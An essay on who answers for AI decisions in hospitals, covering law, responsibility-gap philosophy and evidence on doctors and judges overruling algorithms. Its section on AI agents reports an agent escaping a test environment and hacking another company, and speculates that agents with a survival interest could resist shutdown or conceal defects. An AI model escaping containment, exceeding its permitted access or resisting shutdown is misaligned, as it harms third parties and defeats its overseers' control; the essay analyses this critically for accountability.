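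Someone must be able to review the decision, and a general rule must leave room for unusual cases. A British ministry had a policy of refusing grants for equipment costing less than £25 an item. British Oxygen, which had bought large numbers of gas cylinders at about £20 each, challenged the policy. The House of Lords upheld it in 1970, but said an authority with such a rule must still be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. When Adam Hart raised something new about the patient with the dialysis catheter, the charge nurse told him to follow the protocol.

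Finally, the delegator keeps the power it has delegated. In *Huth v Clarke* (1890), an English court held that a county committee could still use the powers over animal disease that it had passed to a subcommittee. Taking a decision back from an AI system may be legally simple but hard in practice. If a hospital has cut its triage staff and the remaining nurses have had no practice for three years, it can't switch the system off without making patients wait. The power to take decisions back therefore depends on keeping enough people who can still do the work.

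Private hospitals are not usually bound by these rules, and the comparison has limits even for public ones. A court can ask an official why she refused a permit, but an AI system's explanation of its output may not describe how the system produced it. The delegator's recorded reasons therefore matter more, since they may be the only ones anyone can defend under questioning.

### Duties already in law

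The EU's AI Act makes some of these ideas law. It classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think the system poses a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and tell the maker and the regulator. The maker must state in its instructions how accurate the system is and describe the known circumstances in which it could cause harm.

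Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe who could be harmed, how human oversight will work, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. This resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, but the organisation only has to notify a regulator of the results and doesn't need approval. The article applies to emergency triage systems, but not to software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

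The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties on triage systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient therefore does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm. If a court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence and the maker does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The maker can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

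Under the directive, a maker cannot use a contract to exclude or reduce its liability to the injured person. That liability also isn't reduced when a third party, such as a hospital, contributed to the harm, though the maker and the hospital can still dispute who reimburses whom. National law still governs claims that the hospital itself was careless. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove.

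Canada has done more to identify the delegator. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, makes a senior official responsible for each system that a federal department uses to make or support administrative decisions. The official is the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, unless the head of the department names someone else. The official must complete an impact assessment before the system goes into use, publish the results, and make sure people can challenge decisions. The assessment sorts systems into four levels of impact, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. Green's objection applies to that last requirement. The directive doesn't cover most hospitals, which are a provincial responsibility.

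American duties are more scattered. A federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA opposed this requirement when officials proposed it. Texas law requires a human reviewer to make an insurer's decision that care is not medically necessary, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The law also lets the state's insurance department audit how health plans use AI in these reviews without waiting for a patient to sue.

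### If everyone answers, perhaps nobody does

Giving duties to the doctor, the hospital and the maker may let each of them blame the other two. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, noting that large teams write software and combine it with parts made by others. She also criticised software companies for claiming the rights of ownership while denying liability for what they sold. According to Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* (2025), an expert report that year raised the same worry about blame in medicine and was also concerned that some AI tools receive little testing.

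Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from the duty to pay compensation. If a court awards a patient $1 million, each dollar the maker pays reduces what the hospital owes. But even if the maker explains why it never tested the system on dialysis patients, the hospital must still explain why it didn't ask about that testing.

The patient should not have to work out each party's share before collecting damages. Suppose a court awards $1 million and finds the maker 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the doctor 20%, but the maker is bankrupt. If each party pays only its own share, the patient receives $500,000. Under joint and several liability, which allows the patient to collect the whole sum from any of them, the hospital could have to pay the full $1 million and bear the loss. That is hard on the hospital, but the hospital chose the maker and could have checked whether the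 maker was insured. The compulsory insurance that the AMA demands would help both the hospital and the patient.

The hospital is also the natural place for the patient to start asking questions, since it has the records and a contract with the maker. A law could require the hospital to name one official who must give the patient an account of the whole decision, including the maker's part in it, even if the maker eventually pays.

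Liability might also keep useful systems out of hospitals. In the 1,000 cases, doctors alone make 300 errors and the system makes 100. Suppose courts find negligence in a tenth of the doctors' errors, so 30 patients receive compensation. If the maker had to pay for every error its system made, 100 patients would receive compensation. Switching to the system would cut errors by two-thirds but more than triple the number of payouts. Some makers would raise their prices and others would leave the market, and patients would lose a more accurate diagnostic system.

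The EU directive doesn't go that far, because a wrong answer is not necessarily a defect. A court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a system with a well-tested and openly stated error rate may meet that standard. But leaving liability with doctors also deters the use of helpful systems. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports one argument in which a system correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a drug, but the doctor rejects it because departing from the standard of care is legally risky. The AMA has said that worries about liability make physicians hesitant to adopt AI. Moving liability to makers might slow the supply of new systems while making doctors more willing to use existing ones, and it is unclear from the argument alone which effect would be larger.

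Readers also have an obvious reason to be wary of the AMA, since it represents the doctors it wants to protect. It has called for tools that support physicians' judgement without replacing it, and in November 2026 its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. Doctors who want the final say because they exercise judgement must accept some responsibility for exercising it badly. At an AMA panel that Medical Economics covered, one speaker said physicians should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", though he also wanted developers to disclose exactly what their tools can and cannot do.

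Protecting doctors too broadly could also harm patients. Well-chosen overrides can produce better results than the system alone, as in the 1,000 cases, but they take effort. Doctors would have one less reason to make that effort if they were fully protected whenever they accepted the system's answer. The protection should therefore depend on whether the doctor had a fair chance to catch the error and, if so, tried to.

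Hospitals and makers have interests too, and each group tends to assign the burdensome duties to someone else. The argument from control doesn't depend on trusting any of them. It bases responsibility on who could have changed the threshold, hired another nurse, tested the system on dialysis patients or looked at the catheter, which will often be a different party for each action.

### What the delegator should write down beforehand

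Some of this is already in the advice hospitals receive. In a toolkit, the AMA advises health systems to set out the risks of AI tools, their permitted and prohibited uses, who oversees them, and what training staff need, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*. A justification for giving a system final authority would have to go further. An emergency department that wants staff to follow a sepsis system when there is no time to discuss its advice could include the following in its justification.

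1. The decision and its limits. The system may trigger an order for fluids in adults with suspected sepsis, but not in patients on dialysis or with known heart failure. It does not decide who gets an intensive care bed.

2. The alternatives. The hospital compares the rule with leaving doctors in charge, using the system only as an adviser, and treating whenever either of them recommends it. If it decides to keep doctors in charge, it should write down its reasons for that as well.

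3. Evidence from disagreements. Before the rule takes effect, the hospital runs the system on 1,000 of its own patients without showing staff the results. The record states how often the two disagreed and who was right, with separate figures for groups that doctors have reason to worry about. It also says which groups were too small to judge.

4. The weighing of harms. If the threshold is 25%, the hospital says that it counts untreated sepsis as three times as bad as needless treatment, gives its reasons, and names the people who agreed to this, including any patients it consulted.

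5. The override. A nurse who can name a relevant fact that the system lacked may stop the order at once, without a doctor's permission or a threat of discipline, and a doctor then sees the patient. The hospital reports how nurses did when it tested this procedure on a busy shift.

6. The maker's part. The hospital attaches the maker's account of the system's known weaknesses and proof of its insurance. The contract requires notice before any update, allows staff to discuss failures publicly, and does not make the hospital pay for the maker's mistakes.

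7. A point at which to stop. Reviewers examine 40 disagreements a month. If the system is still right in 79% of them, as in the earlier example, it should be right in about 32, and would score 25 or fewer by chance only about one month in a hundred. A score that low suspends the rule until someone finds the cause. The hospital keeps enough trained staff on each shift to work without the system.

8. Warnings and objections. The full test report goes to the people who approve the rule, with its caveats intact. If the kidney specialists opposed the rule, their reasons stay in the record beside the reply.

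9. A name and an expiry date. The medical director signs the document and agrees to explain the rule to patients, staff and inspectors. The rule lapses after a year unless the director, or a successor who has read the file, signs it again.

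## The view that sometimes no one is fully responsible

Suppose a medical director signs a document like that and keeps every promise in it, and a patient still dies because staff followed the rule. Some philosophers think that nobody may deserve blame in such cases, even if the family feels sure that somebody does. Their argument that these responsibility gaps exist has three premises.

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
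2. Sometimes nobody could have foreseen or prevented a particular error by a system that learns.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.

If all three are true, some of the harm that learning systems cause is nobody's fault. This is different from not knowing whose fault it is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it deserves a telling-off, even if you never find out who it was. In a responsibility gap, no such person exists. The chapter denies that AI has to create such gaps, but it agrees that present systems cannot be morally responsible, because blaming someone makes sense only if the blame can affect them. Being able to suffer isn't enough, since nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

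### What Matthias and Sparrow claimed

Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, starting with ordinary machines. If you use a candle properly and your house burns down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users learn what a machine will do from its instructions, so by following them they take over control of the machine and accept responsibility for the results.

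A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagined lifts in an office tower that learn traffic patterns by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the lifts cannot learn without making errors. Matthias also discussed a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its developers had made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm can do real damage, but Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame a programmer who had chosen the less harmful kind of error.

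He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or find new ways of dealing with the harm. He accepted that makers could still be at fault, for example if they failed to warn buyers about the dangers.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, wrote only about war and reached a stronger conclusion. He imagined an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. If its programmers were not negligent and it has learned from experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer who sent the aircraft did not control its choice of target. No one could punish the machine either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to deserve full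 blame.

He thought we owe even our enemies someone who can be held responsible for killing them, so it would be wrong to use weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. But he accepted that some deaths in any war are accidents, and that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place.

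### A careful delegator

Suppose the director's hospital has a system for patients who collapse with chest pain. Some have a clot in the lungs and need a drug that dissolves it. Others have a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and the same drug can kill them. When there is no time for a scan, staff must follow the system unless they can name a relevant fact that it lacked. The director tested the system on 1,000 of the hospital's past patients. As in the earlier example, the system was right in 900 cases and the doctors in 700. She also looked into every group of patients that worried the specialists.

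One night the system recommends the drug. The doctor suspects a torn aorta but cannot point to anything the system has missed. Staff give the drug, and the patient bleeds to death. Engineers rerun the case and cannot explain the error.

On Matthias's account, the director is not responsible for this death because she could neither predict nor control what the system did with this patient. But she knew that something like it would happen, because in her test the system was wrong and the doctors were right 70 times. Matthias dealt with such figures in a footnote, where he wrote that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors, and so not "a useful answer to the responsibility question".

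He is right that no one can tell from a statistic who is to blame for a particular error, as the rodeo example showed. But the director could use the statistic to foresee most of what she needed to when she chose a rule for all her patients. Although nobody controlled which patient the error would affect, she had full control over whether to adopt the rule. She is therefore responsible for exposing patients to the risk, and she can justify doing so because the alternative was worse.

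Deaths that are nobody's fault also happen without AI. If the director had left the doctors in charge, they would have made three times as many errors, many of them despite taking proper care. Some families could then have blamed a careless doctor, but few people would choose a less reliable diagnosis just to have someone to blame if it was wrong.

### Replies to the argument

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, objects that talk of a responsibility gap makes human decisions look inevitable. Engineers, funders, regulators and buyers decide whether to build and use a system that nobody can control and, if they do, whether to accept that nobody answers for it. Johnson notes that the law sometimes holds people liable for outcomes they could not control, and sees good reason to keep humans responsible because this pressures developers to make their products safe.

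The hospital made both decisions Johnson describes. It chose a system whose answers it could not explain, and it named the director to answer for the rule. So the director can't tell the family that the technology has left them nobody to question. But naming her did not make her blameworthy, just as putting a teacher in charge of the cash box does not make her guilty when someone steals it. Johnson can accept this, because by responsibility she means accountability, which she defines as Bovens does.

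Matthias himself has since put more weight on human power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) traces responsibility back to the decision to delegate. In one of her examples, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up, adapting to each person's preferences. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw this, but Porter attributes the harm both to the people who put the robot to work and to those who designed and approved it. This makes it fair to judge them, though not necessarily to blame them. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they weighed the size and likelihood of the risk but ignored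 other moral values, or if their purpose did not justify the risk.

By this test, the director is accountable for the death but not to blame for it, because preventing 200 wrong diagnoses in every 1,000 cases justifies the risk she took. Suppose instead that she had adopted a system no more accurate than her doctors, merely to save on salaries. Porter could then blame her for the death, even though she would have been no better able to foresee this particular error. That seems right, and it weakens the premise about foresight, because people can deserve blame for an error they could not have predicted if they had no good reason to risk it.

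In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace the harm to a human, someone is responsible, and if we cannot, it was a mistake to demand a culprit. By this reasoning, if the director, the doctor and the maker all took proper care, it is hard for the family to hear that no one deserves their anger, but it is not unjust. The same would be true if the patient had died of an allergy that no test could reveal.

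However, a hospital has an incentive to conclude early that the death was no one's fault. Nobody can know that until someone has checked how many cases of torn aorta the test included and whether anyone ignored a warning. Tigard's argument applies only after an honest investigation, so it doesn't justify skipping one.

Maximilian Kiener (2025), who also worked with Baum on the duties of people who deploy AI agents, has written a book about what he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox. In the philosopher Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, yet it would be strange if he felt no more involved than a bystander. Kiener defends a strict form of moral answerability that does not depend on fault. He also argues that taking responsibility could be a normative power, meaning that people can give themselves a new duty by declaring that they accept it,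 much as they do when they promise.

The director could visit the family, tell them that the rule was hers, explain it and say what she will change. By saying "blame me", she would neither admit to carelessness nor become careless. She owes them this visit anyway, because when she signed the rule she agreed to explain it. Kiener's power would matter more for an engineer who trained the system and has no contractual duty to meet the family. But the engineer can decline, so a hospital that wants families to get answers should not depend on volunteers.

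In a separate article, Kiener (2025) rejects the idea of a responsibility gap and argues that AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people. This fits the case if responsibility means owing an explanation, because the maker, the hospital and the director all owe one, but it doesn't follow that any of them deserves blame.

### Blame, answers and compensation

Danaher cites a 2020 report for the European Commission on driverless vehicles, which distinguishes several responsibility gaps: there may be nobody to blame, nobody to give a public account, or nobody to pay. Matthias treated the first two as one when he wrote that a responsible person is someone who should be able to explain herself, or whom others may rightly resent or praise. The careful director can explain herself in detail, with documents, but doesn't deserve resentment.

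A greater worry is that the family could receive no compensation because the director was careful. If the hospital took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails, and a claim that the product was defective may fail as well. Another family with the same loss could collect damages if their hospital had been careless.

Society can close this gap without finding anyone at fault. Matthias noted that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that nobody is to blame for, and Danaher recommends social insurance funds for unexpected harm from machines. If one patient in 10,000 dies in this way and a fund pays $1 million for each death, a charge of $100 per patient covers the payments. Families should not have to give up an explanation to receive the money. A lawsuit is often the only proceeding that can make a hospital explain itself, and families would lose that option if a fund paid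 quickly without investigating.

### Why Danaher welcomes some gaps

Danaher thinks that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, which the replies so far treat as something to close or explain away. He focuses on tragic choices, in which two moral duties conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it has to fail one of them, and may feel that she wronged that patient however good her reasons were.

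Danaher takes his explanation of this feeling from Williams, who holds that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If you believe you got married on a Friday and then learn that the date was a Saturday, you simply drop the belief. But if you want to go to two places this summer and can only go to one, you may still regret missing the other. Some philosophers object that the doctor has no duty to save both patients because she can't, and others that the duty to do the most good outweighs the rest. Danaher replies that the burden is real even if people are only unsure which duty matters more.

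People cope by telling themselves that nothing was lost, by accepting the burden, or by passing the choice to someone else. That person may then suffer instead, as Facebook's content moderators do when they look at traumatic material to spare other users. A machine could make the choice without distress, but Danaher thinks handing it over brings relief only if people do not then insist on tracing responsibility back to a human.

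His argument does not cover the patient with the torn aorta, because the system got a question of fact wrong. It might cover a system that allocates intensive care beds. Suppose two patients need the last bed, which would raise a 50-year-old's chance of survival from 40% to 60% and an 80-year-old's from 20% to 70%. If they survive, the younger patient can expect to live another 30 years and the older one another eight. A system set to save the most lives gives the bed to the older patient, whose chance rises by 50 percentage points instead of 20. A system set to save the most years of life gives it to the younger patient, who gains six expected years (0.2 × 30), while the older patient would gain four (0.5 × 8).

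The system can spare the doctor on duty from choosing between two people she has just met, but someone still has to decide whether it should count lives saved or years of life saved. If the hospital never asked about this, the supplier may have decided without telling anyone.

The main objection is that delegators will use machines to avoid responsibility for choices they ought to own. Danaher discusses what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. In one case, Facebook's automated system had helped advertisers place antisemitic advertisements. The company promised changes but denied responsibility for what had already happened, citing the system's complexity, although it controlled how the system was used and profited from it. A benefits agency could do something similar by calling a budget cut a tragic choice and letting an algorithm pick the people who lose their payments.

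The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources keep all the responsibility they would have had if they had made the decisions themselves. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows is tragic. For example, two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field may be right to go to an arbitrator, and they are not responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. Danaher also argues that when a choice really is tragic, it is often unfair to blame anyone for the result, whether or not a machine was involved.

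But if that is so, the managers can be blameless without a machine. A committee that openly chose between saving more lives and saving more years of life, for reasons it could defend, would deserve no more blame than one that bought software to make that choice. The machine might still make people less inclined to blame the managers, which experiments could test.

As safeguards, Danaher proposes that people delegate a tragic choice only to a system that takes account of the moral trade-offs and that they have good reason to think reliable. They should first discuss openly whether the choice is really tragic and whether the relief is worth the loss of human agency. The insurance funds are a further safeguard.

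These safeguards are hard to reconcile with another of his suggestions, that an opaque system is sometimes preferable because it hides how it balances the competing claims. A hospital cannot openly discuss whether a system makes the right trade-offs if nobody knows what they are. The 80-year-old's family could fairly object to a system that counts years of life, but only if someone tells them it does. Danaher's case for relief is therefore much stronger for the doctor at the bedside than for the delegator, who has time to think and is choosing for strangers.

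### Whether AI agents change the argument

AI agents can carry out long series of actions with little supervision, which seems to leave even more harm outside anyone's control. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking ability when the agent escaped from the test environment through an unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each step.

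DeBardeleben nevertheless thinks that people who say the agent "went rogue" are looking for accountability in the wrong place. OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. An article on AIhub similarly warns that describing an agent's ability to work alone as moral agency helps people deflect responsibility.

According to DeBardeleben, deterrence does change. The fear of losing a job or a licence can stop a person from cutting a corner, but no threat of punishment affects an AI agent as it selects an action. Fining the company may still lead it to set up its agents more carefully. DeBardeleben would make sure that the process that proposes an action is never the only one that approves and audits it. He would not try to restore deterrence by giving agents a strong interest in their own survival, since they might then resist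 shutdown or conceal defects.

Agents also make it harder to be a careful delegator. The director could test one kind of decision on 1,000 past patients, but an agent that orders tests, rearranges the queue and messages staff can combine these steps in ways that her testing did not cover. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make at least one error in about 39% of 500-step series. The director can know that some steps will go wrong, though not which ones, and she decides which steps the agent may take without approval. An agent's unpredictability is a reason to give it fewer permissions, so a delegator who ignored it can hardly use it as an excuse.

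### What remains for the delegator

Nobody deserves blame for the death of the patient with the torn aorta, and neither the director's signature nor a payment to the family changes that. But few real delegators are so careful. Suppose the maker mentioned torn aortas only in an appendix, the director's test included just 12 of them, and the doctor had read the appendix months ago and forgotten it. Each lapse is small and common, and even together they may deserve much less blame than the family thinks a death calls for. It would be unfair to increase the director's share to make up the difference, so in cases like this people bear some responsibility, but no one bears enough to match the harm.

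A delegator can also create a gap by leaving. The report for the European Commission lists an obligation gap, in which nobody has the duty to make sure that a machine avoids harm. If the director moves to another hospital and her successor does not take responsibility for her rule, staff may keep following it while the scanners, the software and the patients change. After the next death, the successor may be right that he never made the rule, and the director may be right that she could not have known what had changed. But the hospital could have prevented this by making someone responsible for the rule, and it should answer for failing to do so.

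## Whether human power to overrule improves decisions

Several of these views depend on the factual question of whether human experts can tell when the system is wrong. If they can, a delegator who gives them the final decision can defend that choice by its results, and Millar and Kerr would have to agree. If they can't, the delegator needs another defence, such as that the patient is owed reasons, and has to admit that some patients will be worse off as a result of the choice.

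In the example of 1,000 cases, a doctor who chose her overrides well improved on the system's results. Real figures on overrides are scarce, because researchers usually measure how well people do with an AI system and don't count their overrides. But doctors with the last word can always copy the system's answer, so if they score lower than the system does alone, then departing from its answers, or never looking at them, hurt their scores more than it helped.

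### Doctors with written cases

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each. The cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect the patients. Each physician was supposed to complete two cases without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. An automated grader compared their plans with specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions and took off more points for errors that could do more harm. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but many AI systems working alone scored higher than the physicians did with AI.

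The chat records help to explain this. Physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did in those chats, so they did have something to contribute. The result supports letting doctors add to a system's plan much more than letting them cut it down. Some omissions may have been harmless, though, since Wu and colleagues suggest that generalists may not think it is their job to spell out every piece of counselling and follow-up.

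Giving humans the final say seems to have lowered accuracy less in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial in which 70 clinicians and a custom GPT system each made their own diagnosis and the system then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the system's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians who used traditional resources. The system alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians it had helped could have been due to chance.

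An average may not show that some decisions improved while others got worse. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that after seeing the AI's advice, physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses, depending on the physician. Some also gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

Doctors gained less from AI in an earlier trial, in which Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases to work through in an hour. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined logs from two trials and found that doctors who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who typed short queries,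 which suggests that the small gain was not due to doctors giving the chatbot too little of the case. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in a later trial with 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points, though each case took about two minutes longer. Access to a model has helped doctors more clearly since Goh's trial, but the best systems still tend to do better alone.

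Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same pattern across 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, especially in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations did better when the humans were better than the AI. According to The Living Library, the experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most of the systems in them are now obsolete. Newer systems are stronger, so there are probably fewer tasks in which humans are better than the AI and the combination can be expected to outperform both.

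All this evidence is about doctors who read the same text as the system. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks. In a written case based on Adam Hart's patient, either the text would have mentioned the dialysis catheter or nobody would have known about it. Such trials therefore leave out the best reason a human could have for overruling the system, which is noticing a fact that the system lacks. They are evidence against giving doctors the last word on the grounds that doctors reason better from the same facts, but they can't show how often doctors notice something the system doesn't have.

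One older experiment suggests that such facts matter. Agarwal and co-authors (2023) gave professional radiologists an algorithm's predictions. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information. A delegator who wants radiologists to correct a system should therefore make sure they can see the patient's history.

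### Who is right when a radiologist and a system disagree

In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026) studied real reports on emergency X-rays. In November 2023 the radiologists worked without AI, and the researchers later ran a fracture detection system on the same images. In February 2024 the radiologists could consult the system if they wanted to. A specialist in bone imaging then judged what each image showed.

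In February the system alone was right in 1,075 of 1,143 cases, and the radiologists were right in 1,067. The system and the radiologists disagreed in 144 cases, and the published totals imply that the system was right in 76 and the radiologists in 68. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, counted disagreements over mammograms for radiologists at different career stages.

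| Readers | Disagreements | System right | Reader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma radiologists without access to the system | 182 | 81 (45%) | 101 (55%) |
| Trauma radiologists with optional access | 144 | 76 (53%) | 68 (47%) |
| Mammography consultants | 319 | 174 (55%) | 145 (45%) |
| Senior residents | 380 | 238 (63%) | 142 (37%) |
| Junior residents | 838 | 560 (67%) | 278 (33%) |

In Singapore, seniority made a large difference, which a single figure for all radiologists would not show. A hospital could reasonably let consultants overrule the system more freely than junior residents.

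The drop from 55% to 47% among the trauma radiologists could have happened without access to the system making them worse. Those who looked at its output could correct their clearest mistakes, which then no longer counted as disagreements. The system also did better on the February images than on the November ones. Some radiologists may never have opened the output, so the 144 disagreements were not necessarily all overrides.

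In the February totals, the radiologists were right more often when they added a finding than when they dismissed one. In 56 cases they reported a fracture that the system had not found, and they were right in 37 (66%). In 88 cases they reported no fracture where the system had flagged one, and they were right in 31 (35%). Across these disagreements, the radiologists made 76 errors and the system made 68. Treating a fracture as present whenever either of them reported one would have produced 50 errors, all false alarms. By the break-even rule, the case for that policy is even stronger if missing a fracture is worse than a false alarm. The hospital could let radiologists add findings freely but ask for a second look before they dismiss one.

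A hospital should be cautious about copying this rule for two reasons. First, the specialist's readings may not be a reliable standard. The figures imply that the radiologists and the system were never both wrong in February, which seems unlikely, so the specialist may have missed some difficult fractures too. The specialist also had no clinical information, so a radiologist who knew where the patient was in pain may sometimes have been right when the study counted a mistake. Second, the rule works partly because half the cases involved a fracture. In Singapore, whoever reported cancer was also usually right, but cancer was present in 70% of the consultants' disagreements with the system. In ordinary screening, where only a few women in 1,000 have cancer, most disagreements would be false alarms.

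Researchers in Sweden also tested AI in real screening practice. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a system scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). In the final results, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group (HealthDay, 2026). The researchers concluded that screening with AI was no worse by this measure.

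In this trial, the system decided how much human attention each scan received, and a radiologist still read every one. The trial is good evidence for that division of work, but it can't show whether the radiologists' power to overrule the system helped, because no group of women had their scans read by the system alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence to justify replacing radiologists. It also finds that accuracy varied so much between studies that a new programme could not rely on the average without checking the system on its own patients.

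### Judges who overrule a risk score

The best evidence about overrides comes from bail decisions. In a large mid-Atlantic US city, an algorithm estimates how likely defendants are to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges can overrule it for any reason. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

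A judge might overrule the algorithm only because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which would reflect different values rather than different skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated what would have happened if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

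On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. But the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so the power to overrule can improve some judges' decisions.

The better judges did not have more experience, and they overruled the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also harder on defendants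 from out of state, although an out-of-state address predicts little. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but the findings are consistent with one another.

It also shows a weakness in letting staff override a system whenever they can name a relevant fact that the system lacked. A judge could name the out-of-state address and sincerely think it relevant. The delegator should therefore check which of the facts staff cite actually predict the outcome, and tell them the results.

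A court can't reserve the power to overrule for the best 10% of judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. *Man and machine* (2026) also cautions that 62 judges is a small sample. The setting was unusual too, because the judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant nothing. A doctor who examines a patient has a better chance of learning something useful, although the study doesn't measure how much better.

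Overrides can also change who bears the errors. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes two cases. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in release. In Virginia, strictly following a sentencing tool would have meant longer sentences for young people, and judges reduced this effect by departing from the tool. A delegator who looked only at total errors would miss both effects.

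### Getting people to check

Explanations meant to help people spot a system's errors can also make its wrong answers more persuasive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level.

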